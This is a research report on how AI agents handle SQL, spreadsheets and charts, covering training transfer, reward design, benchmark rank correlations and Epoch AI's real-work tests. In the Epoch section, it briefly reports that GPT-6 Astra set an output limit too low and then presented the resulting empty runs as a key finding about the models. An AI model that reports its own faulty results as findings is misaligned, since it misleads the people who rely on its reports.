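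Most of the improvement in Calc seems to come from the plans. For UI-TARS-1.5, training alone raised the success rate from 14.5% to 14.9%, plans alone raised it to 25.5%, and both together raised it to 34.0%. Yoon and colleagues tested training alone and plans alone only once each. Adding training to the plans raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 16 out of 47, so the extra benefit of training is less certain than the benefit of the plans.

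The plans draw on the model that writes them as well as on the manual, and that model is almost four times as large as the agent. In one task, UI-TARS-1.5 on its own repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran out of steps. With a plan based on the manual, it opened the cell formatting window with the shortcut Ctrl+1 and finished in five steps. With a plan written without the manual, it found the same window through the menus and finished in seven. The larger model's help was therefore enough for success in this task, and the manual only saved two steps. The comparison of planning and training didn't include plans written without the manual, so it can't show how often this happens.

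Adapting UI-TARS-1.5 to Calc took about 95 hours on three high-end graphics processors and $80 in fees for other models. This costs less than paying people to record demonstrations, but each program needs its own training. A stronger general model may make that training unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, completed 66% of the Calc tasks without it, almost twice as many as the best adapted agent.

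Even with a good plan, an agent can fail by clicking the wrong thing. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for training agents to find the right element on the screen. People carried out more than 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs, and annotators marked the visible buttons, menus and other elements in 56,000 screenshots. An average screenshot has 64 marked elements, each covering about 0.13% of the image.

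The set includes both LibreOffice and OnlyOffice, two office packages that do similar work with different layouts, so that models learn to tell such programs apart. Feizi and colleagues report that models trained on these desktop screens were also good at finding controls on phones and web pages. This suggests that skill at finding a named button carries over fairly well, but it doesn't show that the agents could finish a task in any of these programs.

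### Other database systems and spreadsheet programs

Moving a query to another database system is a smaller change than rewriting it in pandas, but it can still break the query. The earlier query for the March question ends with LIMIT 1. PostgreSQL accepts this, but Microsoft's SQL Server would reject it because it uses TOP 1 near the beginning instead. An agent that sees the error message can correct the query.

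Differences that produce no error are more dangerous. Suppose a query divides North's March sales of 120 by the March total of 210, both stored as whole numbers. BigQuery returns 0.57, but PostgreSQL drops the fraction and returns 0.

Emergence AI traced some mismatches to differences between database systems, but these concern Spider 2.0-Snow's reference queries, so they don't show how often a model makes such mistakes. Comparing scores on Spider 2.0-Snow and BIRD, which runs on SQLite, can't show this either, because the benchmarks also differ in their questions and database sizes.

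With spreadsheets, the effect of a new program depends on how the agent works. An agent that edits an Excel file with a Python library can write the same formulas whether the user will open the file in Excel or in Calc, but the program may lack a function or calculate it differently. The earlier XLOOKUP formula, for example, works in current versions of Excel, but Calc didn't have the function until 2024. An agent that works through the program's window has to find each command in a different set of menus, which is closer to what the phone agents had to do.

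The Calc results of Yoon and colleagues can't be compared with SpreadsheetBench scores to find out how much performance drops when the program changes, because the tasks differ and the Calc agents work through the screen instead of writing code. Measuring that drop would require running the same tasks in Excel and Calc, with the agent working the same way in both.

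## Training on one kind of software and testing on another

The most direct evidence of transfer comes from testing a model on one kind of software before and after training it only on another. If a model's spreadsheet score rises after training only on SQL, something in that training caused the rise. The trained model must be compared with an untrained copy that has the same tools and instructions, because better tools or instructions could also raise the score. The target task must be absent from the training data, which takes some care when benchmarks reuse each other's questions, as nvBench does with Spider's. The checker should run the query or compare the answer, because a model judge may give higher scores to the style that the training taught. It also helps to give another copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as algebra, because reinforcement learning on any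 subject can teach a model to follow instructions and finish its answers properly, which could raise its spreadsheet score.

### From SQL to questions about tables

TAPEX, a small model from 2022, is an early precedent. Cao and colleagues describe it as pre-trained to act as a "neural SQL executor". Given the four-row sales table and the March query, such a model has to produce "North" without running the query in a database. After further training on each set of questions, TAPEX answered 59.1% correctly on WikiTQ and 84.2% on TabFact. Cao and colleagues don't compare it with a copy that skipped the SQL pre-training, so these scores don't show how much that training helped.

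Stoisser, Martell and Fauqueur (2025) tested transfer from SQL more directly in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*. They took two small models, Qwen-7B-Instruct and an 8B Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model, and trained them only on text-to-SQL. They then tested both on CRT-QA, a set of difficult questions about tables that a model answers in words. One question asks whether the racing driver Pedro Rodríguez earned different points in years when he drove a Lotus than in years when he drove a Ferrari.

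The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning on the Clinton collection, which combines 26 text-to-SQL datasets. Some copies learned from the queries alone, while others learned from worked reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini had written, after a second model had removed faulty examples. In the second stage, the copies trained on worked reasoning went through reinforcement learning on BIRD.

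| Model and training | Clinton (SQL) | BIRD (SQL) | CRT-QA (tables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 37.4% | 2.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama, queries only | 62.1% | 1.3% | 33.7% |
| Llama, worked reasoning | 56.3% | 4.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama, reasoning and reinforcement | 57.0% | 8.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 46.1% | 11.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, queries only | 56.6% | 6.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen, worked reasoning | 53.6% | 9.5% | 45.2% |
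| Qwen, reasoning and reinforcement | 52.2% | 15.5% | 56.1% |

Training on queries alone made both models worse at questions about tables. It also lowered their scores on BIRD, so they had learned to answer the Clinton questions without getting better at SQL in general. Worked reasoning made up for the loss in Llama but not in Qwen. Stoisser and colleagues suggest that the compressed Llama model had more to gain from explicit steps. Reinforcement learning then added about 11 points on CRT-QA for each model, nearly all of their improvement.

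### Rewards that never run the query

Stoisser and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that also appears in most of the other studies here. The model writes eight queries for each question, and the training compares every query's reward with those of the other seven:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

If two of the eight queries get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful queries get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes queries like the first two more likely. But if all eight fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. Small models often fail all eight, so researchers usually give partial credit.

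Four rewards give partial credit. The "execution" reward is 1/(x + 1), where x is o3-mini's estimate of how many changes the query needs to match the reference query. The second reward measures the longest stretch of text that the two queries share, and the third compares them clause by clause. For the fourth, o3-mini grades the query on a six-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Excellent".

None of these rewards requires running the query. Suppose a model omits the March filter in the earlier example. If o3-mini counts that as one change, the execution reward is 1/2. Another model might find the top region correctly with a nested query, but if rewriting that query to match the reference takes four changes, the reward is only 1/5.

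In *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) ran the queries instead and gave partial credit based on the share of returned columns that were right, the share of required columns that were returned, and whether the number of rows matched. The answer "North, 120" would score 0.5, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.83. This reward has the opposite weakness, since the query without the March filter also returns "North" and gets full marks. With this method, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B improved from 47.6% to 56.1% on BIRD. Papicchio and colleagues tested the trained model only on SQL, so their result doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other tools.

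Stoisser and colleagues didn't run the queries in their tests either, partly because they lacked some of the databases. They used o3-mini to grade the queries instead, and it marked only 25.4% of OpenAI o1's answers to the BIRD questions as correct. Papicchio and colleagues, who ran the queries, measured 51.0% for o3-mini itself. Their test was easier because they gave the models only the relevant tables, but o3-mini, as the grader, probably also rejected many queries that return the right result. The CRT-QA scores are more trustworthy because short answers such as "Yes" are easier to compare than whole queries.

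With the text-overlap reward alone, Qwen's score on CRT-QA rose from 45.2% to 54.3%, which was most of the gain it made with all four rewards, but its BIRD score fell from 9.5% to 9.1%. Either the judge missed a real improvement in SQL, or the model got better at questions about tables for some other reason, such as learning to reason more carefully before answering. In the published answer to the Rodríguez question, the model wrote something like an SQL query before replying "Yes". This fits the idea that it was using its SQL training, but it is only one example.

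The result is encouraging evidence that SQL training can help with tables, but it comes from two small models and one target dataset. Training a third copy on mathematics and testing it on CRT-QA would have helped show whether the SQL mattered.

### Training on unrelated subjects

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with their Guru dataset in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained separate copies of two Qwen models on 3,000 examples from each of six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and questions about tables. Another copy trained on all 18,000 examples. Most rewards came from fixed rules or from running code, and the rule for table questions was that the model's answer had to match the correct one.

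The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other areas, but improved little on table questions unless the training included tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen plenty of mathematics and code in their original training, so any practice could bring out those skills, whereas tables were less familiar and the models had to learn new skills to handle them.

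This makes it less likely that the gains on CRT-QA came only from general practice in reasoning. The comparison is indirect, though, because the models and table questions were different, and Guru's programming tasks are mostly coding problems, which are less like table questions than SQL queries are.

Practice in general reasoning also did little to improve models' SQL. Papicchio and colleagues found that every model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning did worse on BIRD than its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary 70B Llama model scored 54.8%, while the version trained to imitate DeepSeek scored 46.5%.

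The copy trained on all six areas matched or beat the specialised copies in their own areas. Its training data included the same 3,000 table examples used for the table specialist, so the other 15,000 examples did not appear to hurt its performance on tables. If this also holds for office software, a developer could train one model on SQL, spreadsheets and charts together instead of relying on transfer between them.

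Transfer was weak even between sets of table questions. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 7B model on the full Guru collection, which includes table questions from HiTab and MultiHiertt but not FinQA. They compared it with three other 7B models trained mainly on mathematics or science.

| Table questions | Part of Guru's training? | Guru 7B | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | Yes | 74.2% | 50.4–54.4% |
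| MultiHiertt | Yes | 44.9% | 31.6–38.1% |
| FinQA | No | 34.7% | 34.3–37.6% |

Guru led by 7 to 24 points on the two table datasets it was trained on. On FinQA, a third table dataset, it had no advantage over models that were never trained on tables, although the 32B version led by less than a point. All these models may have improved on FinQA over their untrained versions, but training on the other two datasets helped no more than training on mathematics did.

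### Formulas on unfamiliar tables

Cao and colleagues found that models trained to write spreadsheet formulas improved more on unfamiliar tables than copies trained to answer in words. They trained on five sets of questions and held out two others, TableBench and AIT-QA, which is about airlines. The models learned first from examples by GPT-4o and then through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.2 for a formula that ran but gave a wrong answer.

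| Model and form of answer | AIT-QA before | AIT-QA after | TableBench before | TableBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, formulas | 20.0% | 81.3% | 10.3% | 36.6% |
| Llama 8B, words | 59.6% | 85.7% | 21.3% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, formulas | 52.4% | 79.1% | 26.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, words | 73.6% | 85.4% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

Much of Llama's 61-point gain on AIT-QA must come from learning to write formulas at all, because the untrained model could already answer 59.6% of the questions in words. Many of the formulas for AIT-QA also probably just pointed to a cell. TableBench is stronger evidence because its questions are harder. Qwen gained 13 points there with formulas but only 2 with words, so what it learned about calculating with formulas helped on new tables.

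Cao and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with better results on unfamiliar data. This holds for AIT-QA, where reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on examples by 5 to 6 points for formulas. But on TableBench, Qwen scored 35.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 35.6% with fine-tuning alone. Combining the two methods gave both models their best TableBench scores.

Fine-tuning on examples helped here, whereas fine-tuning on SQL queries made Stoisser and colleagues' models worse at answering questions about tables. A likely reason is that Cao and colleagues' models wrote formulas in both training and testing, while the SQL models were trained to write queries and then tested on answering in words. Cao and colleagues' experiment therefore shows transfer to new tables within the same task, but doesn't test whether learning formulas helps with SQL or charts.

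### Practice in Excel

In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the larger job of editing Microsoft Excel workbooks. Its model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, is very small by current standards.

They collected 5,928 training tasks from ExcelForum, one of the forums behind SpreadsheetBench, using only posts from 2024 onwards. Coding agents such as Claude Code produced the reference workbooks from the forum discussions, and a program removed those with errors. They then trained the model with tools for inspecting and changing a workbook. After each attempt, Excel recalculated the file, and the model received a reward of 1 if every target cell matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

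The model's score on SpreadsheetBench rose from 12.0% to 23.4%, but only part of this came from training:

| Change | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.0% | – |
| Scaffold with instructions for spreadsheet work | 15.6% | 3.6 points |
| Full set of spreadsheet tools | 19.3% | 3.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 4.1 points |

Nearly two thirds of the gain came before the training began. One task shows how a tool can help. The model had to delete every column with a certain word in its heading. It wrote a Python program that checked the columns from left to right and deleted each match as it went. When the program deleted column 2, the old column 3 became column 2, and the program skipped it by going on to the new column 3. The full set of tools includes one that deletes all the chosen columns in a single operation, so the model doesn't have to keep track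 of shifting column numbers.

Training also cut the agent's turns per task from about 20 to about 11 and shortened its responses by roughly a third. The agent wrote "I'm really stuck" in 21.3% of its SpreadsheetBench attempts before training and in 0.8% after 50 training steps.

Chi and colleagues then tested the model on 1,660 specialist tasks in fields such as finance, supply chains and human resources. Its score rose from 8.4% to 17.2%. They don't report how much of this gain came from the scaffold, the tools or the training. If the 8.4%, like the 12.0%, came from the model without the new scaffold and tools, training may again account for less than half of the gain.

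The improvement was also concentrated in finance. The percentages for each field imply about 146 additional successes, 130 of them in finance, although finance made up two thirds of the tasks. In the other fields, the model's successes rose from about 5 to 21 out of 540. Its score on property workbooks stayed at 1.1%.

The specialist tasks and the forum questions cover different subjects, but the agent worked in Excel in both, and the same automatic process produced both sets of reference workbooks. Some of the transfer could therefore come from learning patterns in how that process builds workbooks. The experiment is good evidence that practice on ordinary spreadsheet questions helps with finance workbooks, but it doesn't include databases or chart making.

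### When training makes a model worse elsewhere

Training in one environment can also damage performance in another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama model in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (searching for products in an online shop), Sokoban (pushing a box through a maze) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks).

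These are the success rates for a model that had first learned from examples of the three environments other than Sokoban. Bold marks the environment each copy then trained in.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
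| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. In a second set of tests, with a model that had not seen the examples, 4 of 6 fell. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, even though the scores are averages over three training runs. The paper also gives two different WebShop scores for the ALFWorld copy, 30.5% in one table and 17.8% in another, both well below the starting score.

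The early examples protected the skills they covered. Training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without the examples, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with them. However, skills the examples didn't cover became more fragile. Training in WebShop had almost no effect on the Sokoban score without the examples, but cut it from 14.1% to 9.0% with them. For an office agent, this suggests including some spreadsheet and chart examples before intensive training on SQL.

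Reasoning step by step also helped preserve other skills. The copy of the model trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5% on WebShop with this reasoning, but only 1.0% when it was trained and answered without it. The SQL experiment suggests the same effect, since training on queries alone lowered CRT-QA scores, while training on worked reasoning and then with reinforcement learning raised them.

Liu and colleagues found that models kept more of their other skills after training in environments with a lot of information to read and long plans to carry out. Realism mattered less, as training on the box-pushing puzzle harmed other skills less than training on the household chores. To test the effect of information, they added irrelevant details to the training tasks, such as the colour of a wall. The copy trained on WebShop with these details scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without them,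 and did better than before its training.

Untidy workbooks and large schemas might have a similar effect, but none of the four environments resembles office software closely enough to show this. SQL and spreadsheets also have more in common than shopping and box-pushing do, so training on one may do less harm to performance on the other.

### From one set of charts to another

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between chart datasets in *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 1,749 tasks from Text2Vis, which ask for a short written answer and the Python code for a chart. A reply in the wrong format earned no reward. Otherwise, half of the reward depended on the written answer, a quarter on the code and a quarter on the picture. Smaller Qwen models judged the answers and pictures during training, and GPT-4o did most of the scoring in the final tests.

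The researchers then tested the models on three other chart benchmarks without further training. These are the results for the 7B model, with readability and correctness on a scale of up to 5:

| Benchmark | Code that ran | Readability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisEval, untrained | 57% | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| VisEval, trained | 72% | 2.50 | 1.37 |
| nvBench, untrained | 75% | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| nvBench, trained | 93% | 3.47 | 3.28 |
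| PandasPlotBench, untrained | 65% | 2.42 | 2.49 |
| PandasPlotBench, trained | 75% | 3.32 | 3.37 |

The model improved on all three. Part of the gain in correctness comes from having more charts to score. The scale starts at 1, so an average of 0.69 is possible only if charts that failed to appear counted as zero. On that assumption, the nvBench charts that did appear improved from about 3.1 to 3.5, a smaller gain than the one in the table.

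Training improved the charts more than the answers. On new Text2Vis questions, the readability score rose from 2.81 to 3.84, but the share of correct written answers rose only from 27% to 31%. VisEval remained difficult, with a correctness score of 1.37 after training. Its questions often involve several tables, while each Text2Vis question provides only one. Text-to-SQL training gives models practice in joining tables, so it might help with the part of VisEval that chart training barely improved.

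None of the studies discussed here tests that idea by training a model on SQL or spreadsheets and then having it make charts. Rahman and colleagues do report one discouraging comparison between existing models. Before any chart training, the general Qwen2.5 7B wrote working chart code for 77% of the Text2Vis tasks, while the version specialised in programming did so for 32%. But the gap may reflect trouble with the required reply format more than trouble with charts.

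A direct test would train one copy of a model on SQL and another on unrelated problems, then compare both with the untrained model on VisEval. It should score a chart's data separately from how the chart is drawn, because SQL practice could improve the numbers without making the labels easier to read. Researchers using the Clinton collection for training would first need to remove nvBench from it.

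## Whether models that score well on one benchmark score well on the others

Most offices choose between finished models instead of training their own, often with only a few published scores to go on. It helps them to know whether a model that is better than another at spreadsheets will also be better at charts or database queries. One way to check is to rank the same models on two kinds of task and measure how closely the rankings agree. All the rank correlations below were calculated for this report from published scores, not taken from the papers.

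### How to calculate a rank correlation

*SpreadsheetBench 2* has scores for eight models on 97 template tasks, where the model fills gaps in a small workbook, and on 24 chart tasks. In this table, the best model has rank 1, and tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Templates | Charts | Template rank | Chart rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.58% | 62.50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
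| GPT-5.2 | 35.05% | 45.83% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.87% | 41.67% | 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.77% | 33.33% | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.56% | 41.67% | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| GLM-5 | 17.53% | 37.50% | 6.5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17.53% | 25.00% | 6.5 | 7 | 0.25 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7.22% | 16.67% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 9. With n for the number of models, the calculation is:

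```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))
                 = 1 − 6 × 9 / (8 × 63)
                 = 0.89
```

The result is 1 if both rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is slightly inaccurate when models tie, but the exact method also gives 0.89 here.

The eight models form 28 pairs, two of which tie on one kind of task. In 24 of the other 26, the model that did better on templates also did better on charts. The two exceptions both involve DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on templates but lost to them on charts.

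### What eight models can show

If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this high would come up less than 1% of the time, so the agreement is probably real. Its strength is much less certain. If these eight models were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

The middle of the chart ranking is also uncertain. Five models, from GPT-5.2 down to DeepSeek-V3.2, are within 12.5 points of one another, or three charts. Even if their order were the reverse of their template ranking, the correlation would still be 0.47, because Claude would stay first and Qwen and MiniMax last. Most of the agreement between the chart and template rankings therefore comes from one clearly strong model and two weak ones.

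The same paper's other scores show why nobody should read much into the exact figure. These are the correlations between all four kinds of task:

| | Financial modelling | Debugging | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Financial modelling | – | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Debugging | – | – | 0.63 |

Model rankings on financial modelling and debugging agree least, although both tasks require changes to the cells of large workbooks and are scored by the same checker. Rankings on charts, which a model judge scores, agree better with those on financial modelling than the debugging rankings do. This doesn't show that building a financial model has more in common with drawing a chart than with repairing a workbook, because the low agreement is mostly due to DeepSeek-V3.2, which came second in debugging and last in financial modelling. It completed 10 of the 100 debugging tasks,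 and only 9 tasks separate the best model from the worst, so chance results on a few workbooks could change the order.

### Five models on three kinds of chart task

DV-World, the chart benchmark by Meng and colleagues, allows a similar comparison. Its three parts cover charts inside spreadsheets, charts adapted in code, and vague requests that the agent has to clarify with a simulated user. Only five models have scores for all three parts. Their ranks are in brackets.

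| Model | Spreadsheet charts | Charts in code | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.48 (1) | 51.44 (1) | 34.43 (3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.24 (2) | 43.04 (4) | 35.09 (2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.27 (3) | 44.67 (3) | 25.68 (5) |
| Grok-4 | 30.75 (4) | 48.81 (2) | 40.43 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.73 (5) | 36.63 (5) | 31.34 (4) |

The five models' rankings on spreadsheet charts have a correlation of 0.6 with their rankings on charts in code and 0.1 with those on the dialogue tasks. Five models are too few to show from this that charting skill carries over to code but not to conversations. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 have a correlation of at least 0.6 with any given ranking, so an unrelated ranking would match this well 17.5% of the time. Only perfect agreement would pass the usual test for ruling out chance.

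The last three models are also within 0.54 points of one another on spreadsheet charts, while a typical model's score varied by about 2 points between runs, so their order is close to random. Depending on that order, the correlation with charts in code could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, and the correlation with dialogue anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6. These ranges overlap too much to tell which correlation is higher.

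### Why scores rise together

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't prove that two tasks depend on a shared skill, because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. General ability is a confound, a third factor that raises both scores.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a spreadsheet score is the sum of general ability and a skill specific to spreadsheets, and a chart score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated skill specific to charts. If G is the standard deviation of general ability across the models tested, and S is that of each specific skill, then:

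```
correlation = G² / (G² + S²)
```

If general ability varies widely (G = 20 points) and specific skills vary less (S = 10), the correlation is 400/500, or 0.8, even though the specific skills are unrelated. If a buyer considers only the leading models, whose general ability is similar (G = 5), and S is still 10, the correlation on the same tasks falls to 25/125, or 0.2.

In DV-World, the correlation between spreadsheet-chart and dialogue scores depends heavily on which models are included. It is 0.58 across the ten models with scores for both, much higher than the 0.1 for five models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B come last and second to last on both, and without them the correlation falls to 0.17. Grok-4 ranks seventh on spreadsheet charts and first in dialogue, and leaving out only Grok-4 raises the correlation to 0.82.

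In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score highest on templates, and none of the five open models beats any of them on charts. The correlation between template and chart scores is 0.89 across all the models, but 0.62 across the five open models alone.

In principle, researchers can remove the effect of general ability with a partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains among equally capable models. When both tasks have the same correlation r with general ability, the formula is:

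```
partial correlation = (correlation − r²) / (1 − r²)
```

If r is 0.90, the 0.89 correlation between templates and charts falls to (0.89 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.42, which would suggest a substantial shared skill. If r is 0.94, it falls to 0.05, which would suggest almost none. Eight models are too few to measure r precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

Chance errors in the scores have the opposite effect. They change the models' ranks at random, which usually makes two rankings agree less than the underlying abilities do. Some of the disagreement in DV-World probably comes from these errors, so its low correlations don't show that the skills are separate.

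### One number for general ability

Several projects combine many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chose these values to fit published results as closely as possible:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
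```

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one two units above should score 88%. When the slope is steep, a small difference in capability changes the score a lot. Because all models share a scale, researchers can compare two that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

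The formula describes each model by a single number, its capability, so two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark. If one is better at charts and the other at SQL, that difference counts as a departure from the formula. A good fit shows that general ability explains much of the variation between models, but the departures may still matter to someone who needs only charts.

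The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates it separately for some fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A buyer who chose it for programming because of its overall score would have picked the model that scored lower of the two on the programming benchmarks. The gaps are small, though, and estimates change. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the same models overall scores of 169 and 166.

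None of this work provides much evidence about office data tools. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined mostly test reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes another widely used index, which has nine tests: three of knowledge work and two each of coding, science and general ability. None of the nine names refers to SQL, spreadsheets or charts, although the knowledge-work tests may include such tasks. It is therefore still unknown how closely scores on SQL, spreadsheets and charts follow general ability.

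### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models at the top of its index can do real jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the output met, judged by the standard for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

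Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average score of 65%. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them. The average may also overstate the models' ability, because they may have met mainly the easier rubric items.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just scored a record 174 on the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest index scores.

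A high general score therefore does not guarantee that a model's work will be good enough for a particular job. But the evidence is narrow, because the October set had only 11 tasks and both the work and the standards come from a single organisation.

GDPx, another test from November, was built by the research firm SemiAnalysis and covers more kinds of work. Its 206 tasks span 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although the model did badly in software engineering. "Real work" evidently takes more than one skill too, and the overall leader can be a poor choice for a particular field.

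Several of Epoch AI's tasks involved data or charts. The October set covered graphic design, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, short research reports and research project design. In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

In another October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A chart of those results could have led to the wrong conclusion even with accurate numbers and clear labels.

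Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Its staff now partly automate that step. The finding that no model met the standard therefore excludes a task that a model could mostly do. Models seem good enough to make a routine chart in a known format, but not to decide what a new chart should show. Hong and colleagues similarly found that, across the tasks, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgement.

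### What a buyer can infer from a spreadsheet score

A large gap between two models' spreadsheet scores is moderately good evidence that the higher-scoring model will also make better spreadsheet charts. On the template tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, 19 pairs of models were more than 10 points apart. In 18 of these pairs, the model with the higher template score had the higher chart score, and in the other pair the chart scores were tied. But these pairs come from only eight models on one benchmark, all run in the same scaffold. A score from a different product or scaffold is weaker evidence.

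A buyer can infer little from a small gap between two models' scores. Eight pairs of models had different scores on templates but were less than 10 points apart, and the better model also did better on charts in six of them. In DV-World, where most of the models were closer together, the model that was better at spreadsheet charts was also better at charts in code in 7 of 10 pairs, and at dialogue in 5 of 10, no better than chance. Errors in a benchmark's reference answers can also reverse a lead of a few points.

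The evidence is weaker still for database queries, because neither *SpreadsheetBench 2* nor DV-World includes text-to-SQL. A general model that is far ahead on spreadsheets will probably write better queries too, since general ability helps with both, but this is a guess rather than a measured result. It may not hold for models trained mainly for one tool, such as the text-to-SQL models that did poorly on the data behind Power BI charts.

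None of these comparisons lets a buyer predict how often a model will succeed. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models finish in the same order on both benchmarks, but the best one could still complete 90% of the spreadsheet tasks and 10% of the chart tasks. Success rates can also differ widely between types of task in the same program. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on both template and debugging tasks, but its success rate was more than four times as high on the template tasks.

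An office has to try a model on some of its own charts or queries to estimate the model's success rate on them. If the model gets 15 of 20 typical tasks right, its true success rate is probably between about 53% and 89%. That range is wide, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a model that usually works from one that usually fails.
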